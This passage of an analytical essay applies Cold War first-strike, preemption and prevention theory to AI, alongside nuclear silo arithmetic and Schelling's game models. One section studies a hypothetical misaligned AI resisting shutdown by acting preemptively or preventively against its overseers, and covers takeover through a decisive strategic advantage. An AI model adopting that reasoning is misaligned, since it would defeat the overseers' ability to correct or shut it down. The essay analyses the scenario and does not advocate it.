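# First-strike advantage and preemption: nuclear strategy applied to AI

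## What do first strike, preemption and prevention mean?

In nuclear strategy, a first strike is an attack launched before the opponent has attacked, meant to destroy or cripple its ability to retaliate. American strategists developed much of the theory in the 1950s and early 1960s, when they feared that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy the American bomber force on the ground. Much of their work concerns attacks driven more by fear than by aggression. A government that would prefer peace may still attack if it thinks that war is coming anyway and that the side that strikes first will fare better.

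Some writers have since applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence. They ask whether an AI system with its own aims might act against people before they could switch it off, and whether people might have reason to act first against a system they only suspect. Both questions rely on a few Cold War terms, several of which sound alike but mean different things.

### Bombers, missiles and submarines

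In the early 1950s, the United States relied on the bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC) to deliver nuclear weapons, and SAC kept its aircraft and bombs on a few crowded airfields. The overseas bases were the most exposed. Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), which brought the problem to a wide public, estimated that Soviet forces could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive yield on bases near their borders as on targets an ocean away. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, a 1954 paper from RAND, which advised the Air Force, argued that a bomber force safe from attack deters war while a vulnerable one is "an urgent invitation". It predicted that Soviet leaders, unless desperate or bungling, would attack only if they were highly confident of destroying most of SAC.

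Missiles then took away most of the warning time. A bomber raid lasted hours or days, but an intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles fired from submarines or neighbouring countries often took less than ten. Submarines were also the most lasting remedy, because an attacker could not easily find them. The US Navy argued that a modest number of missiles at sea would deter an attack as well as a much larger number on land, and would give a president more time to decide.

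In 1958 the American and Soviet governments discussed surprise attack at a conference in Geneva. It failed because the Americans wanted technical safeguards, while the Soviet delegation wanted to talk about US forces in Germany. The economist Thomas Schelling did more than anyone to turn these worries into a theory. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* recounts that he referred to the conference and an official American report of 1957 when he explained where his idea of stability came from.

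### The vocabulary of the first strike

Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a first strike and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. The usual example is a missile submarine on patrol, but survival is only one of the six hurdles Wohlstetter listed. A retaliatory force must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy its targets in spite of shelters. Submarines survive well, but an attacker might jam their long-distance radio links or destroy the centres that would send the order. Weapon counts are therefore a poor measure of deterrence. A country can match its rival's arsenal and still have no reliable way to strike back, because one outdated bomb on the right airfield could destroy many modern aircraft.

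Counterforce means targeting the opponent's weapons and command systems, while countervalue means targeting cities and industry. The two ideas were already competing in 1946. Bernard Brodie thought of the atomic bomb as a weapon against cities. William Borden replied that an attacker in a nuclear war should use surprise to hit the enemy's nuclear forces first, since it could always attack the cities later. Counterforce is in one sense the more humane policy, but Schelling counted counterforce weapons as the dangerous kind because a weapon that can disarm the other side puts a "premium on haste", while one that can only hit cities gives neither side a reason to hurry.

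Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, used the term "splendid first strike" for one that destroys essentially all of the opponent's means of retaliation. An exchange between Wohlstetter and the journalist Richard Rovere illustrates the idea. Rovere had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles, because the bombs would do terrible damage. Wohlstetter answered that the bombs would probably never arrive. Even if the bombers were kept at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, he put the odds of a bomber surviving the attack at about one in a million. The few already in the air would still have to get through an alert air defence.

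First-strike advantage is the difference between a side's prospects if it attacks first and its prospects if it is attacked first. The difference was large for the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) in the early 1950s because an enemy attack could destroy its bombers on the runway before they could fly their missions. These prospects are political as well as military. In October 1973, Israel saw a military case for hitting Egypt first but held back because of the diplomatic consequences. A large first-strike advantage also does not make war attractive by itself. Wohlstetter called deterrence "a matter of comparative risks" and worried that Soviet leaders facing defeat in a smaller war, or fearing an American attack, might judge a surprise attack less risky than doing nothing.

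A use-it-or-lose-it incentive is pressure to use a capability now because it may soon be destroyed or taken away. President Eisenhower felt this pressure about his bombers, which might never take off if they waited, though he took comfort in being able to recall them once they were in the air. Wohlstetter pointed out that nobody could reliably recall a missile after launch, so a leader would need much clearer evidence before firing one, and might wait too long or never fire at all.

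Crisis instability means that a crisis gives each side reason to attack because waiting is dangerous. Glasser's *Nuclear pre-emption and crisis stability, 1985-1990* ties it to incentives to strike first in a crisis and notes that there is more than one type. In Europe in 1983, for example, Soviet SS-20 missiles could reach most NATO bases on the continent within minutes, and the new American Pershing II could hit command posts in the western Soviet Union in about seven minutes. In a serious confrontation, leaders on either side would have had almost no time to tell an attack from a false alarm, and each side knew that the other was in the same position.

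### Preemption and prevention

In preemption, the attacker strikes because it believes the opponent is about to attack. In prevention, the attacker strikes because it expects the opponent to become more dangerous later, though no attack is imminent. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, explains that a preemptor wants to strike first rather than second, while a preventer wants to fight sooner rather than later.

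Preemption differs from prevention in that the attacker believes an enemy attack is imminent. The standard example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, when Israeli leaders expected their neighbours to attack shortly. German leaders in 1914 had a preventive motive. They did not expect Russia to invade that summer, but they thought it was industrialising so fast that Germany would soon be unable to beat it.

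Preemption and prevention differ in what a government loses by waiting. A government facing an imminent attack could lose the chance to strike first within hours or days. If the attack is still a year away, it loses very little by waiting, since it can preempt later. A government with a preventive motive loses relative strength over months or years, through the rival's growth, a new weapon or the decline of an ally.

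Preemption and prevention require different evidence. A government considering preemption has to estimate weapons that already exist, which is straightforward in principle even if its intelligence is poor. Intentions are harder to judge, because an army that is visibly preparing for war may still not be committed to starting one. Prevention depends on a forecast of capabilities that do not yet exist, and such forecasts can be badly wrong. In 1914, as RAND notes, the Germans acted on an overestimate of the pace of Russian development. Governments considering prevention also tend to judge intentions from general beliefs about a type of regime or leader, and when the feared weapon is terrible enough, they may act on the mere possibility of attack.

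Definitions of preemption differ on how much evidence it requires. The US Department of Defense reserved the word for attacks based on "incontrovertible evidence" of an imminent enemy attack. RAND found that too narrow for analysis, since a strike against a likely but uncertain attack has the same motive. Vergara argues in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* that a war is preemptive if it is certain that the other side will unjustly violate rights, whether tomorrow or much later. This definition has some appeal, but attacks that are certain are usually also imminent, because a distant attack leaves time for deterrence, diplomacy or a change of government.

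The same act can often be called either preemptive or preventive. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Soviet missiles posed a long-term threat, which suggests prevention, but the chance to destroy them was shrinking by the day, a time pressure more typical of preemption. Israel's leaders faced the same combination when they decided in 1981 to bomb the Iraqi reactor at Osirak. In 1914, Germany had both motives. It feared Russia's growth, which gave it a reason to fight that year. Once the July crisis had begun, Germany, Russia and France each had a reason to move first, because it was widely believed that attacking armies would win.

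Governments have reason to call their attacks preemptive, because international law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defence and usually rejects preventive ones. Washington and London called the 2003 invasion of Iraq preemption, but RAND classed it as preventive because Iraq did not appear poised to launch an attack that could not have been preempted later. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, suggests that much of the distinction expresses a moral preference and has little analytic content. That seems too strong, because the three questions separate 1967 from 2003 well enough, and it is useful to know when their answers are mixed, as over Cuba. RAND treats preemption and prevention as ends of a continuum and calls both anticipatory attack.

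### The AI scenario and its assumptions

The AI version of the problem requires a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of the people responsible for it. The AI reasons strategically, predicting what others will do and planning accordingly. It has a one-domain lead, meaning it is superior to human defenders in a single field, such as cyberattack or biology, but not overall. It also has overseers, the people and institutions able to monitor, modify or shut it down. Neither side is sure of the other's strength or intentions.

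Most of this is assumption. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues for the first two elements. Companies want systems that pursue goals on their own, but they can't reliably specify those goals, because a trained system learns them indirectly and may apply them in unintended ways in a new setting. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more power and resources, which gives a system a reason to compete for them. For strategic reasoning, he cites Strachan and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-4 beat people on most tests of inferring what others believe. These are reasons to take the scenario seriously, but they do not show that such an AI will exist. A model can be good at answering questions about other people's beliefs without having goals that would lead to conflict.

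Another assumption is that the AI's lead is limited to one domain. This differs from Goldstein, whose AI has roughly the whole range of human abilities. It is also an assumption that the overseers can shut the system down, at least if the system is capable and might resist or copy itself elsewhere. If they couldn't, the AI would have no deadline.

The argument from uncertainty requires the fewest assumptions. Goldstein observes that nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a probability of winning a conflict, and that there is no record of earlier conflicts between people and AI. He also notes that uncertainty alone does not make the two sides disagree, since both might be equally unsure and settle on the same odds. He worries that an AI may analyse the evidence quite differently from people, that either side may bluff, and that people may assume the AI is docile.

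The scenario matters only when the AI has a middling amount of power. A very weak AI may have goals its overseers oppose, but it can do little to pursue them, and the overseers have time to correct it. At the other extreme, Goldstein compares humanity facing a very powerful AI to an anthill. A person who steps on an anthill doesn't need a theory of conflict, because the ants can't do anything to them. Writers on AI risk use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for enough superiority to completely dominate all opponents. An AI that securely held such an advantage could carry out a splendid first strike whenever it liked and would lose nothing by waiting. A lead in one domain is a much smaller advantage. It may let the AI do great harm but still leave it open to shutdown by means outside that domain, and it may disappear once the defenders catch up.

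Preemption and prevention can describe the actions of both an AI and its overseers, provided that a shutdown counts as an attack on the AI. It can count as one even if the AI has no fear of death, because a system that has been switched off can no longer pursue its goals. An AI that acts because it expects to be shut down tonight is preempting, while one that acts because better monitoring will arrive next year is acting preventively. Overseers preempt when they shut down a system they believe is about to attack, and they act preventively when they shut it down because the next version will be harder to stop.

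Neither preemption nor prevention covers an AI that attacks only because its targets are weak, when it faces no threat of shutdown. RAND calls the human equivalent opportunistic aggression and leaves it out of its study of anticipatory attack. It doesn't count Pearl Harbor as an anticipatory attack either, because Japan struck the American fleet to clear the way for a conquest it had already planned.

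## What would disarm a nuclear opponent?

To disarm a nuclear opponent, an attacker must destroy almost every weapon the opponent could fire back, and do so before the opponent fires. In the 1950s, many Western commentators thought this was impossible. The columnist Joseph Alsop argued that Soviet forces would have to hit 400 bases in the NATO countries alone within a very short time. Wohlstetter answered that Alsop had overestimated the number of bases by more than a factor of ten, and that a superpower could fire a thousand missiles or more anyway.

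Costs also favoured the attacker. By Wohlstetter's figures, a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and a missile costing about 16 million dollars might destroy it on the ground. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the defender lost at least ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spent. The United States could not easily protect its bombers by keeping them in the air, since they flew an average of 31 hours a month, about 4% of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs.

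The same reasoning explains his estimate that a bomber in Rovere's example would have a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. When there are few targets, a large arsenal can make up for very poor missiles. Ten thousand missiles aimed at ten bombers is a thousand per bomber, so even if each missile had only a 1.4% chance of destroying its target, a bomber would survive about one time in a million.

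Kahn brought these questions to a much larger audience with *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which grew out of lectures at Princeton and, according to the Hudson Institute's *Herman Kahn*, sold 30,000 copies. Kahn thought the situation was worst when both sides were vulnerable, because even a minor crisis or accident might then start a war. A well-protected force is safer for both sides because the enemy can see that its owner has no need to be "trigger-happy".

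An attacker might also settle for less than Kahn's splendid first strike. Wohlstetter noted that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered well. He could imagine Soviet leaders expecting, in some circumstances, to lose considerably fewer people than that to American retaliation.

### The arithmetic of a strike on silos

In the 1960s both superpowers began putting missiles in silos, underground shafts of steel and concrete that only a very close explosion can destroy. To estimate the result of an attack, analysts start with the single-shot kill probability, the chance that one warhead destroys one silo.

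This probability depends on two distances. The lethal radius, R, is how close the warhead has to explode to destroy the silo. It shrinks as the silo gets harder and grows roughly with the cube root of the warhead's yield. The circular error probable, C, measures accuracy, and is the radius of the circle around the target in which half of the warheads land. If the misses scatter evenly in all directions in the usual bell-curve pattern, the kill probability for a warhead that works is:

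P = 1 − (1/2)^((R/C)²)

The probability is 50% when R equals C and about 94% when R is twice C. Some missiles also fail on the way, so the analyst multiplies this probability by the missiles' reliability. With 96% reliability, 94% becomes 90%.

Accuracy matters far more than yield in this formula. An attacker can double R/C by halving the typical miss distance or by using a bomb with eight times the yield.

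Suppose the defender has 1,000 silos and each attacking warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its target, independently of the others. A silo then survives one warhead 10% of the time and two warheads 1% of the time, so an attack with two warheads per silo leaves 10 silos on average. The chance that it destroys all 1,000 is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

| Warheads per silo | Total warheads | Average silos left | Chance that none is left |
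|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | effectively zero |
| 2 | 2,000 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 4 | 4,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

An attack that destroys 99% of the silos is therefore almost certain to fail as a splendid first strike. The ten remaining missiles are also in a better position than Rovere's ten bombers, because they have already survived the attack. Someone still has to order their launch, but without an effective missile defence most would reach their targets.

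The weakest assumption here is that warheads succeed or fail independently. If planners have overestimated a missile's accuracy or underestimated the hardness of the silos, every warhead is less effective than they think. At a true kill probability of 70%, two warheads per silo would leave about 90 silos instead of 10. Even if their estimates were right, 100 silos would survive if some shared fault made the second warhead fail wherever the first had failed. Planners cannot rehearse the whole attack to check for these problems.

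### Multiple warheads, submarines and missile ceilings

If every missile carries one warhead, attacking silos uses up more missiles than it destroys. Suppose each side has 1,000 such missiles in silos, and one side fires all of its missiles, one at each enemy silo. If about 90% of them destroy their targets, the enemy still has about 100 missiles and the attacker has none.

Missiles with several warheads reverse this result. The American Peacekeeper and the Soviet SS-18 could each carry ten. If both sides have 1,000 such missiles, the attacker can send two warheads to every enemy silo with just 200 missiles. It keeps 800 missiles, and the enemy keeps about ten. These missiles tempt both sides to strike first, because each one is both an excellent first-strike weapon and an excellent target. Their owner has an incentive to launch them before they are destroyed, and the other side knows it.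 In 1993 the United States and Russia signed the START II treaty, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but it never took effect.

Submarines and mobile launchers reduce the temptation to strike first because an attacker has to find them before it can hit them. This holds even though a submarine is a valuable target, since one boat may carry as many as 200 warheads. If an attacker had a 90% chance of finding and sinking each of ten submarines at sea, it would sink all ten only about 35% of the time, and a single surviving submarine could destroy much of the attacker's country. A country with a force like this can therefore wait out a crisis.

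Schelling concluded that an arms control treaty with a low limit on missiles can make a first strike easier, because a smaller force leaves fewer survivors and a small amount of cheating matters more. Suppose a treaty allows each side 20 single-warhead missiles in silos, and one side hides 30 extra. It can fire two missiles at each enemy silo, keep ten in reserve, and have about an 82% chance of destroying all 20 enemy missiles. If the treaty allows 1,000 missiles each, the same 30 hidden missiles make almost no difference. Even if the cheater fires everything it has, about 97 enemy missiles survive.

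The argument applies best to fixed missiles that an attacker can locate. A small fleet of well-hidden submarines can be safer from a first strike than a large field of silos, so a treaty that limits the number of warheads on each missile or protects submarines may do more for stability than one that only lowers the total number of weapons.

### Launch on warning

A government can also protect missiles in vulnerable silos by firing them before an attack arrives. Under this policy, called launch on warning, it retaliates on evidence from satellites and radar, without waiting for a nuclear explosion on its territory. The arithmetic above then no longer holds, because an attacker gains little by destroying empty silos. But a false alarm can now start a nuclear war, and the government has only minutes to discover the mistake.

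Such an alarm occurred in the Soviet Union just after midnight on 26 September 1983. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was monitoring computers that searched satellite data for American launches. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), a siren went off and the word "Launch" appeared on his screen. The system then reported five missiles. Petrov judged that a real American attack was very unlikely to begin with so few, and he reported a malfunction. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

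He reasoned from the fact that a disarming strike takes thousands of warheads. That reasoning would have helped him much less if the false alarm had shown a thousand missiles.

### Lieber and Press on better counterforce weapons

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that disarming strikes have become more feasible since the Cold War. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, traces their joint work back to "The End of MAD?" (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction). In that 2006 article, they modelled a surprise American attack on Russia's long-range nuclear forces and found a good chance that it would destroy all of them. The result depended heavily on surprise. At the time, Russia kept most of its submarines in port and most of its mobile launchers at their bases, and moving even a few of them during a crisis could have spoiled the attack.

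*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) extended the argument beyond Russia. Countries have protected their arsenals mainly by hardening and concealing them. According to Lieber, leaps in weapons accuracy have undercut hardening, and a revolution in remote sensing has undercut concealment. In the formula for kill probability, the yield needed for a given chance of destroying a silo falls with the cube of the typical miss distance, so a weapon ten times as accurate needs only about a thousandth of the yield. Smaller explosions also produce less fallout, which weakens one reason a government might have for holding back.

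In the correspondence *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas replied that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for applying their claim to American missile submarines. This is a serious objection to the idea of a new era that threatens every arsenal, including the American one. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that the United States could threaten other countries' arsenals, since Russian and Chinese forces rely more on silos and mobile launchers.

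Other critics dispute how much a successful strike would matter. A chapter published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, describes an "optimistic" school, which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal strongly deters attack because the attacker can't rule out some retaliation. On that view, an attacker with a 90% chance of a splendid first strike still faces a 10% chance of losing cities. Lieber and Press draw the opposite lesson, that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. Their advice against reductions fits Schelling's point about low ceilings. But better counterforce weapons give the other side more reason to adopt launch on warning.

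### Could AI make a disarming strike possible?

AI has revived the debate over whether a state could disarm a nuclear opponent. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to take away a rival's second-strike capability. A state could destroy the weapons, disable the systems that command them, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever was left. They think AI will help with all three but probably won't fully achieve any of them.

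Submarines are the hardest targets. Radar barely works underwater, sound travels through the sea in complicated ways, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. An AI system might combine sonar with magnetic sensors and satellite radar searches for faint wakes on the surface. The defender could respond by jamming the sensors or by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy concedes that the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines rather well at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. However, the Navy never tracked them well enough for a splendid first strike.

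Mobile launchers look easier to find, since spotting a known type of vehicle in a mass of satellite images is the kind of task AI does well. An attacker without an exact location has to bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, so a smaller search area means fewer warheads are needed. But a defender can hide launchers under netting or in tunnels, or build decoys, without advanced AI of its own.

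The political scientist James Fearon reaches a similar conclusion in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. His main argument is that a leader couldn't be confident a disarming strike would work, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right at once and no one could test the strike beforehand. A strike that depended on a thousand independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, would succeed only about 37% of the time. Fearon doesn't see how even a very advanced AI could give a leader a reliable estimate of the odds.

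Wohlstetter had warned against taking comfort from uncertainty, because a defender's ignorance of the attacker's missiles does nothing to deter an attacker who knows them well. This warning doesn't undermine Fearon's argument, which concerns the attacker's own doubt, but his argument does depend on leaders noticing that doubt. Lalwani expects that if an AI system told a president where all of China's nuclear weapons were, the president would question whether the system was foolproof. But according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, even though AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

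Winter-Levy sees the most uncertainty in command systems. The American one consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, too deep for a nuclear weapon to destroy. AI could help an attacker break into the networks that carry warnings and orders. But the attacker couldn't safely test its malware on the real target, because the test might look like the start of a war. Fearon adds that the damage would usually be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. Some countries have also planned for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if an attack destroyed its leadership.

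Missile defence has to hit objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, within half an hour of launch, and tell warheads from cheap decoys. Winter-Levy cites talk of spending around 3.5 trillion dollars over 20 years on an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Fearon mentions Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing, and suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance.

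The best argument that AI could make a disarming strike possible is about cost. Pimpale argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that the obstacles to such a strike have been expensive rather than physically impossible to overcome, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Its rival could build more missiles, but would pay more for each one than the leader paid to stop it. This argument applies Wohlstetter's point about bombers and missiles to a rival that has fallen behind in AI.

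Pimpale's own numbers don't fully support this conclusion. In his illustration, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so a tenfold saving would only make the costs equal. He shows defence winning with a $100,000 interceptor, which would require a hundredfold saving. Even the tenfold saving is doubtful. Research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending at the two launch companies whose accounts he examines, so if AI made all of that free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from components and manufacturing. He argues that many components are expensive mainly because of engineering and testing, which is plausible for a part such as a satellite's navigation sensor but harder to assume for everything that has to be built and launched.

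His case also requires the weaker country to respond too slowly. Winter-Levy agrees that this could happen. If AI gives one state new abilities faster than its rivals can adapt, those rivals could be temporarily vulnerable. Thousands of new satellites would be easy to see and give rivals some warning, but they might not be able to see a sudden improvement in how a state analyses data it already collects.

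Winter-Levy and Lalwani also accept that a less than splendid strike could still tempt someone. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so destroying enemy weapons is worthwhile even if some survive. Most academic theorists of deterrence reply that no leader would choose a war that destroyed even a few cities. They would see little significance in AI that raised the expected share of weapons destroyed from 90% to 98%, but it might matter a great deal to a government that already believed war was coming.

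States may act on these fears well before anyone has a disarming capability. Winter-Levy expects some to hand launch authority to lower-ranking officers or to drive mobile launchers faster, both of which raise the risk of accidents. Pimpale expects states to rely more on launch on warning, which would protect the missiles but create more chances for a false alarm like the one in 1983.

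## How can fear alone lead two sides to attack?

A government that relies on launch on warning could start a nuclear war by mistake. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) studied a related danger, that two governments that both prefer peace will attack because each thinks the other may be about to. He asked whether this could happen to two rational players who understood their situation. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

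### The householder and the burglar

A householder hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. Even if he doesn't think that, he may think the householder expects him to shoot. That expectation would give the householder a reason to fire, which would give the burglar a reason to fire sooner. This reasoning has no obvious stopping point.

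The same problem arises between partners who distrust each other. Two business partners may each be tempted to run off with the firm's money before the other does. When the police are closing in on a gang, its leaders may want to kill members who might inform, which gives those members a reason to inform.

Schelling suspected that fear worked as a "multiplier". Each side's temptation to attack might be too slight to matter by itself, but it might grow as each side allowed for the other's fear. He first tried to model this as a list of probabilities: the chance that the other side simply wants to attack, the chance that it thinks we want to, the chance that it thinks we think it wants to, and so on. He gave this up because each probability would be a separate guess, unconnected to the one before, so the total could be almost anything.

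### Why a known danger does not multiply

Schelling then tried a simple game. Each player gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 0.5 and the victim −0.5. Each player also has a fixed chance of attacking when he shouldn't, whether through madness, accident or a hidden preference for war, and both players know both chances.

Suppose the chance is 20% for each player. If the other player has decided to wait, waiting is worth 0.64 on average and attacking is worth 0.4, so both players wait and the danger stays at 20%. If the chance is 80% for each, waiting is worth only 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Fear adds nothing to the danger when the chance is below 50%, but it makes war certain once the chance is higher than that.

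The players' fears don't multiply because both players can make the same calculation. If the burglar can see that a 20% risk is too small to make the householder shoot, he has no reason to fear a preemptive shot. The householder can see this too, so he has no reason to fear that the burglar will shoot out of fear. Schelling got the same result when he let the players take turns.

However, one dangerous player is enough to cause a war. If the burglar has an 80% chance of shooting and the householder only 20%, the householder shoots in self-defence. The 20% chance alone would not have made the burglar shoot, but he can work out that the householder will, so he shoots too.

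A player can therefore gain by making himself less able to surprise his opponent, or even by paying for the opponent's alarm system. Schelling compared this to two wary partners who each keep a padlock on the firm's vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business.

### A game with two stable outcomes

Schelling's problem is easiest to see in a game where both sides do well if they wait and badly if they fight. The invented numbers below show what one side gets.

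| | Other side waits | Other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 10 | −100 |
| **Strike** | 5 | −50 |

Neither side wants a war here, since even a successful surprise attack is worth less than peace. But the game has two stable outcomes, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. If both sides expect peace, both wait and get 10. If each expects the other to attack, both strike and get −50, because a side that waited would get −100.

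How much fear it takes to move from peace to war depends on the cost of each mistake. A side that strikes an opponent who would have waited loses 5, the difference between 10 and 5. A side that waits for an opponent who strikes loses 50. If p is the chance that the other side strikes, waiting is better only while:

5 × (1 − p) > 50 × p

Schelling's general rule is that a side should wait as long as the odds of an attack are lower than the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly waiting. In this case the loss from wrongly waiting is ten times as large, so the odds have to be below one to ten, which means a probability p below 1/11, or about 9%. A government that is 90% sure of its rival's peaceful intentions would still attack, because the remaining 10% chance is above that threshold.

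Now suppose both sides have weapons that would survive a first strike. An attacker can no longer escape retaliation, so striking an opponent who waits yields −80, and both sides striking yields −95. The other two payoffs stay the same. Attacking an opponent who would have waited now lowers a side's payoff by 90, while waiting when the opponent attacks lowers it by only 5, so waiting is better until p reaches 18/19, about 95%.

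Retaliation hardly helps the victim, who still gets −100, but it raises the threshold for striking first because the attacker now has so little to gain. If a false alarm made a government think there was a 60% chance of an attack, it would strike at once with vulnerable forces but wait for more evidence with survivable ones. War is still a stable outcome because a government that is certain of an attack does slightly better by striking first, which is the logic of damage limitation.

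### How warning systems can multiply fear

Schelling eventually found a multiplier in warning systems. One also arises easily if people shoot from nervousness, because each person's fright makes him more dangerous and so frightens the other, but Schelling wanted a theory about rational decisions.

A warning system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, for example by identifying a seagull as a bomber. On a fixed budget, a government can usually reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. If it thinks an attack has become more likely, it will sensibly accept weaker evidence before it launches, which makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm. Its rival is then in more danger and has a reason to accept weaker evidence too.

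Suppose each side starts with a 2% chance of attacking by mistake during a crisis, and adds half a percentage point for every point of danger it sees in the other. The two sides settle at 4% each. If they add 0.9 points instead, they settle at 20%, high enough that a government with vulnerable forces in the game above would attack on purpose. If they add a full point or more, the danger keeps growing. Schelling's condition for stability is that the product of the two sides' responses is less than one.

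The responses need not go in this direction. If the rival has become more alert, an attack on it is less likely to succeed, so launching by mistake has worse consequences. That gives a government some reason to be more careful.

Both sides would usually be safer if both made their warning systems less sensitive. Schelling found that two identical sides required to have identical systems would do best with no warning system at all, provided that even a successful surprise attack was worth less than peace. But an agreement to reduce sensitivity would be very hard to enforce, because sensitivity depends largely on how long commanders will wait to be sure, which inspectors can't observe, and the first evidence of cheating might be a war. Schelling thought it more practical for both sides to buy better equipment, with the richer side perhaps paying for some of the other's.

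### Small private doubts

In Schelling's simple game, both players know exactly how dangerous the other is. Later theorists dropped this assumption and found that fear can then spread much further.

*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the theory, describes a game in which each leader knows his own cost of attacking but not the other's. A few leaders are hawks who would attack no matter what they expected the other side to do. The rest prefer peace, but if an attack is coming they would rather strike first.

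A simplified example shows how the fear spreads. Suppose 1% of possible leaders are hawks, who will attack regardless. Another 1% would attack if they thought there was a 1% chance of being attacked, another 1% if they thought the chance was 2%, and so on. The hawks make the chance of an attack at least 1%. That is enough to make the next group attack, which raises the chance to 2%, and eventually every leader attacks, even though 99% of them are not hawks and would have preferred peace. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap, after Thomas Hobbes, who argued that the righteous have to suspect everyone because they can't tell who is wicked.

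The result depends on how the leaders differ. In the simplified version, if no leader had a threshold between 5% and 10%, the process would stop at 5%. Leaders who would never attack first would also limit it. Getting from the hawks to the most reluctant leader also takes a hundred steps of reasoning, and Schelling had doubted that anyone had the "intellectual stamina" for very long chains. The model is better evidence that peace can be fragile than that a few hawks would cause a war in practice.

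*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, working paper 2008, published 2010) reached a similar result from a different kind of doubt. In its model, each side estimates the value of peace with a small error that the other side can't see. A side with a low enough estimate attacks regardless of what it expects the other to do. A side with a slightly higher estimate may attack too, because it worries that the other's estimate might be that low. This worry then spreads to sides with still higher estimates.

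The spread stops at some cutoff. A side whose estimate falls exactly on the cutoff thinks the other side's estimate is about equally likely to be above or below it. Two identical sides therefore stay at peace only if waiting is the better choice against an opponent who is as likely to strike as to wait. This is true even when the errors in their estimates are tiny.

Peace does not hold in the game with vulnerable forces. Against an opponent as likely to strike as to wait, waiting is worth −45 and striking −22.5, so striking is better. If retaliatory forces would survive a first strike, waiting is still worth −45 but striking is worth −87.5, so peace holds. Striking becomes the better choice when the chance of being attacked exceeds 9% in the first game, which is too low a threshold to withstand small private doubts, and 95% in the second, which is high enough.

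Chassang and Padró i Miquel also concluded that more weapons don't always make peace more secure. Weapons increase the harm an attacker can expect to suffer, but they also make it worse to be attacked first. Nuclear weapons are so destructive that they usually deter attacks more than they encourage them, whereas semi-automatic rifles in a civil war may do the opposite. Unequal arsenals can even help keep the peace, because the stronger side has little to fear and the weaker side gains little by striking first. The weaker side still needs enough weapons to deter an attack.

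### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained why peaceful states find it so hard to remove these doubts. He defined the security dilemma as the fact that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. A homeowner can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors, but the navy that Britain needed to protect its shipping could also be used to seize Germany's trade and colonies. When Germany built a large fleet of its own before the First World War, British leaders saw it as a means of invading Britain.

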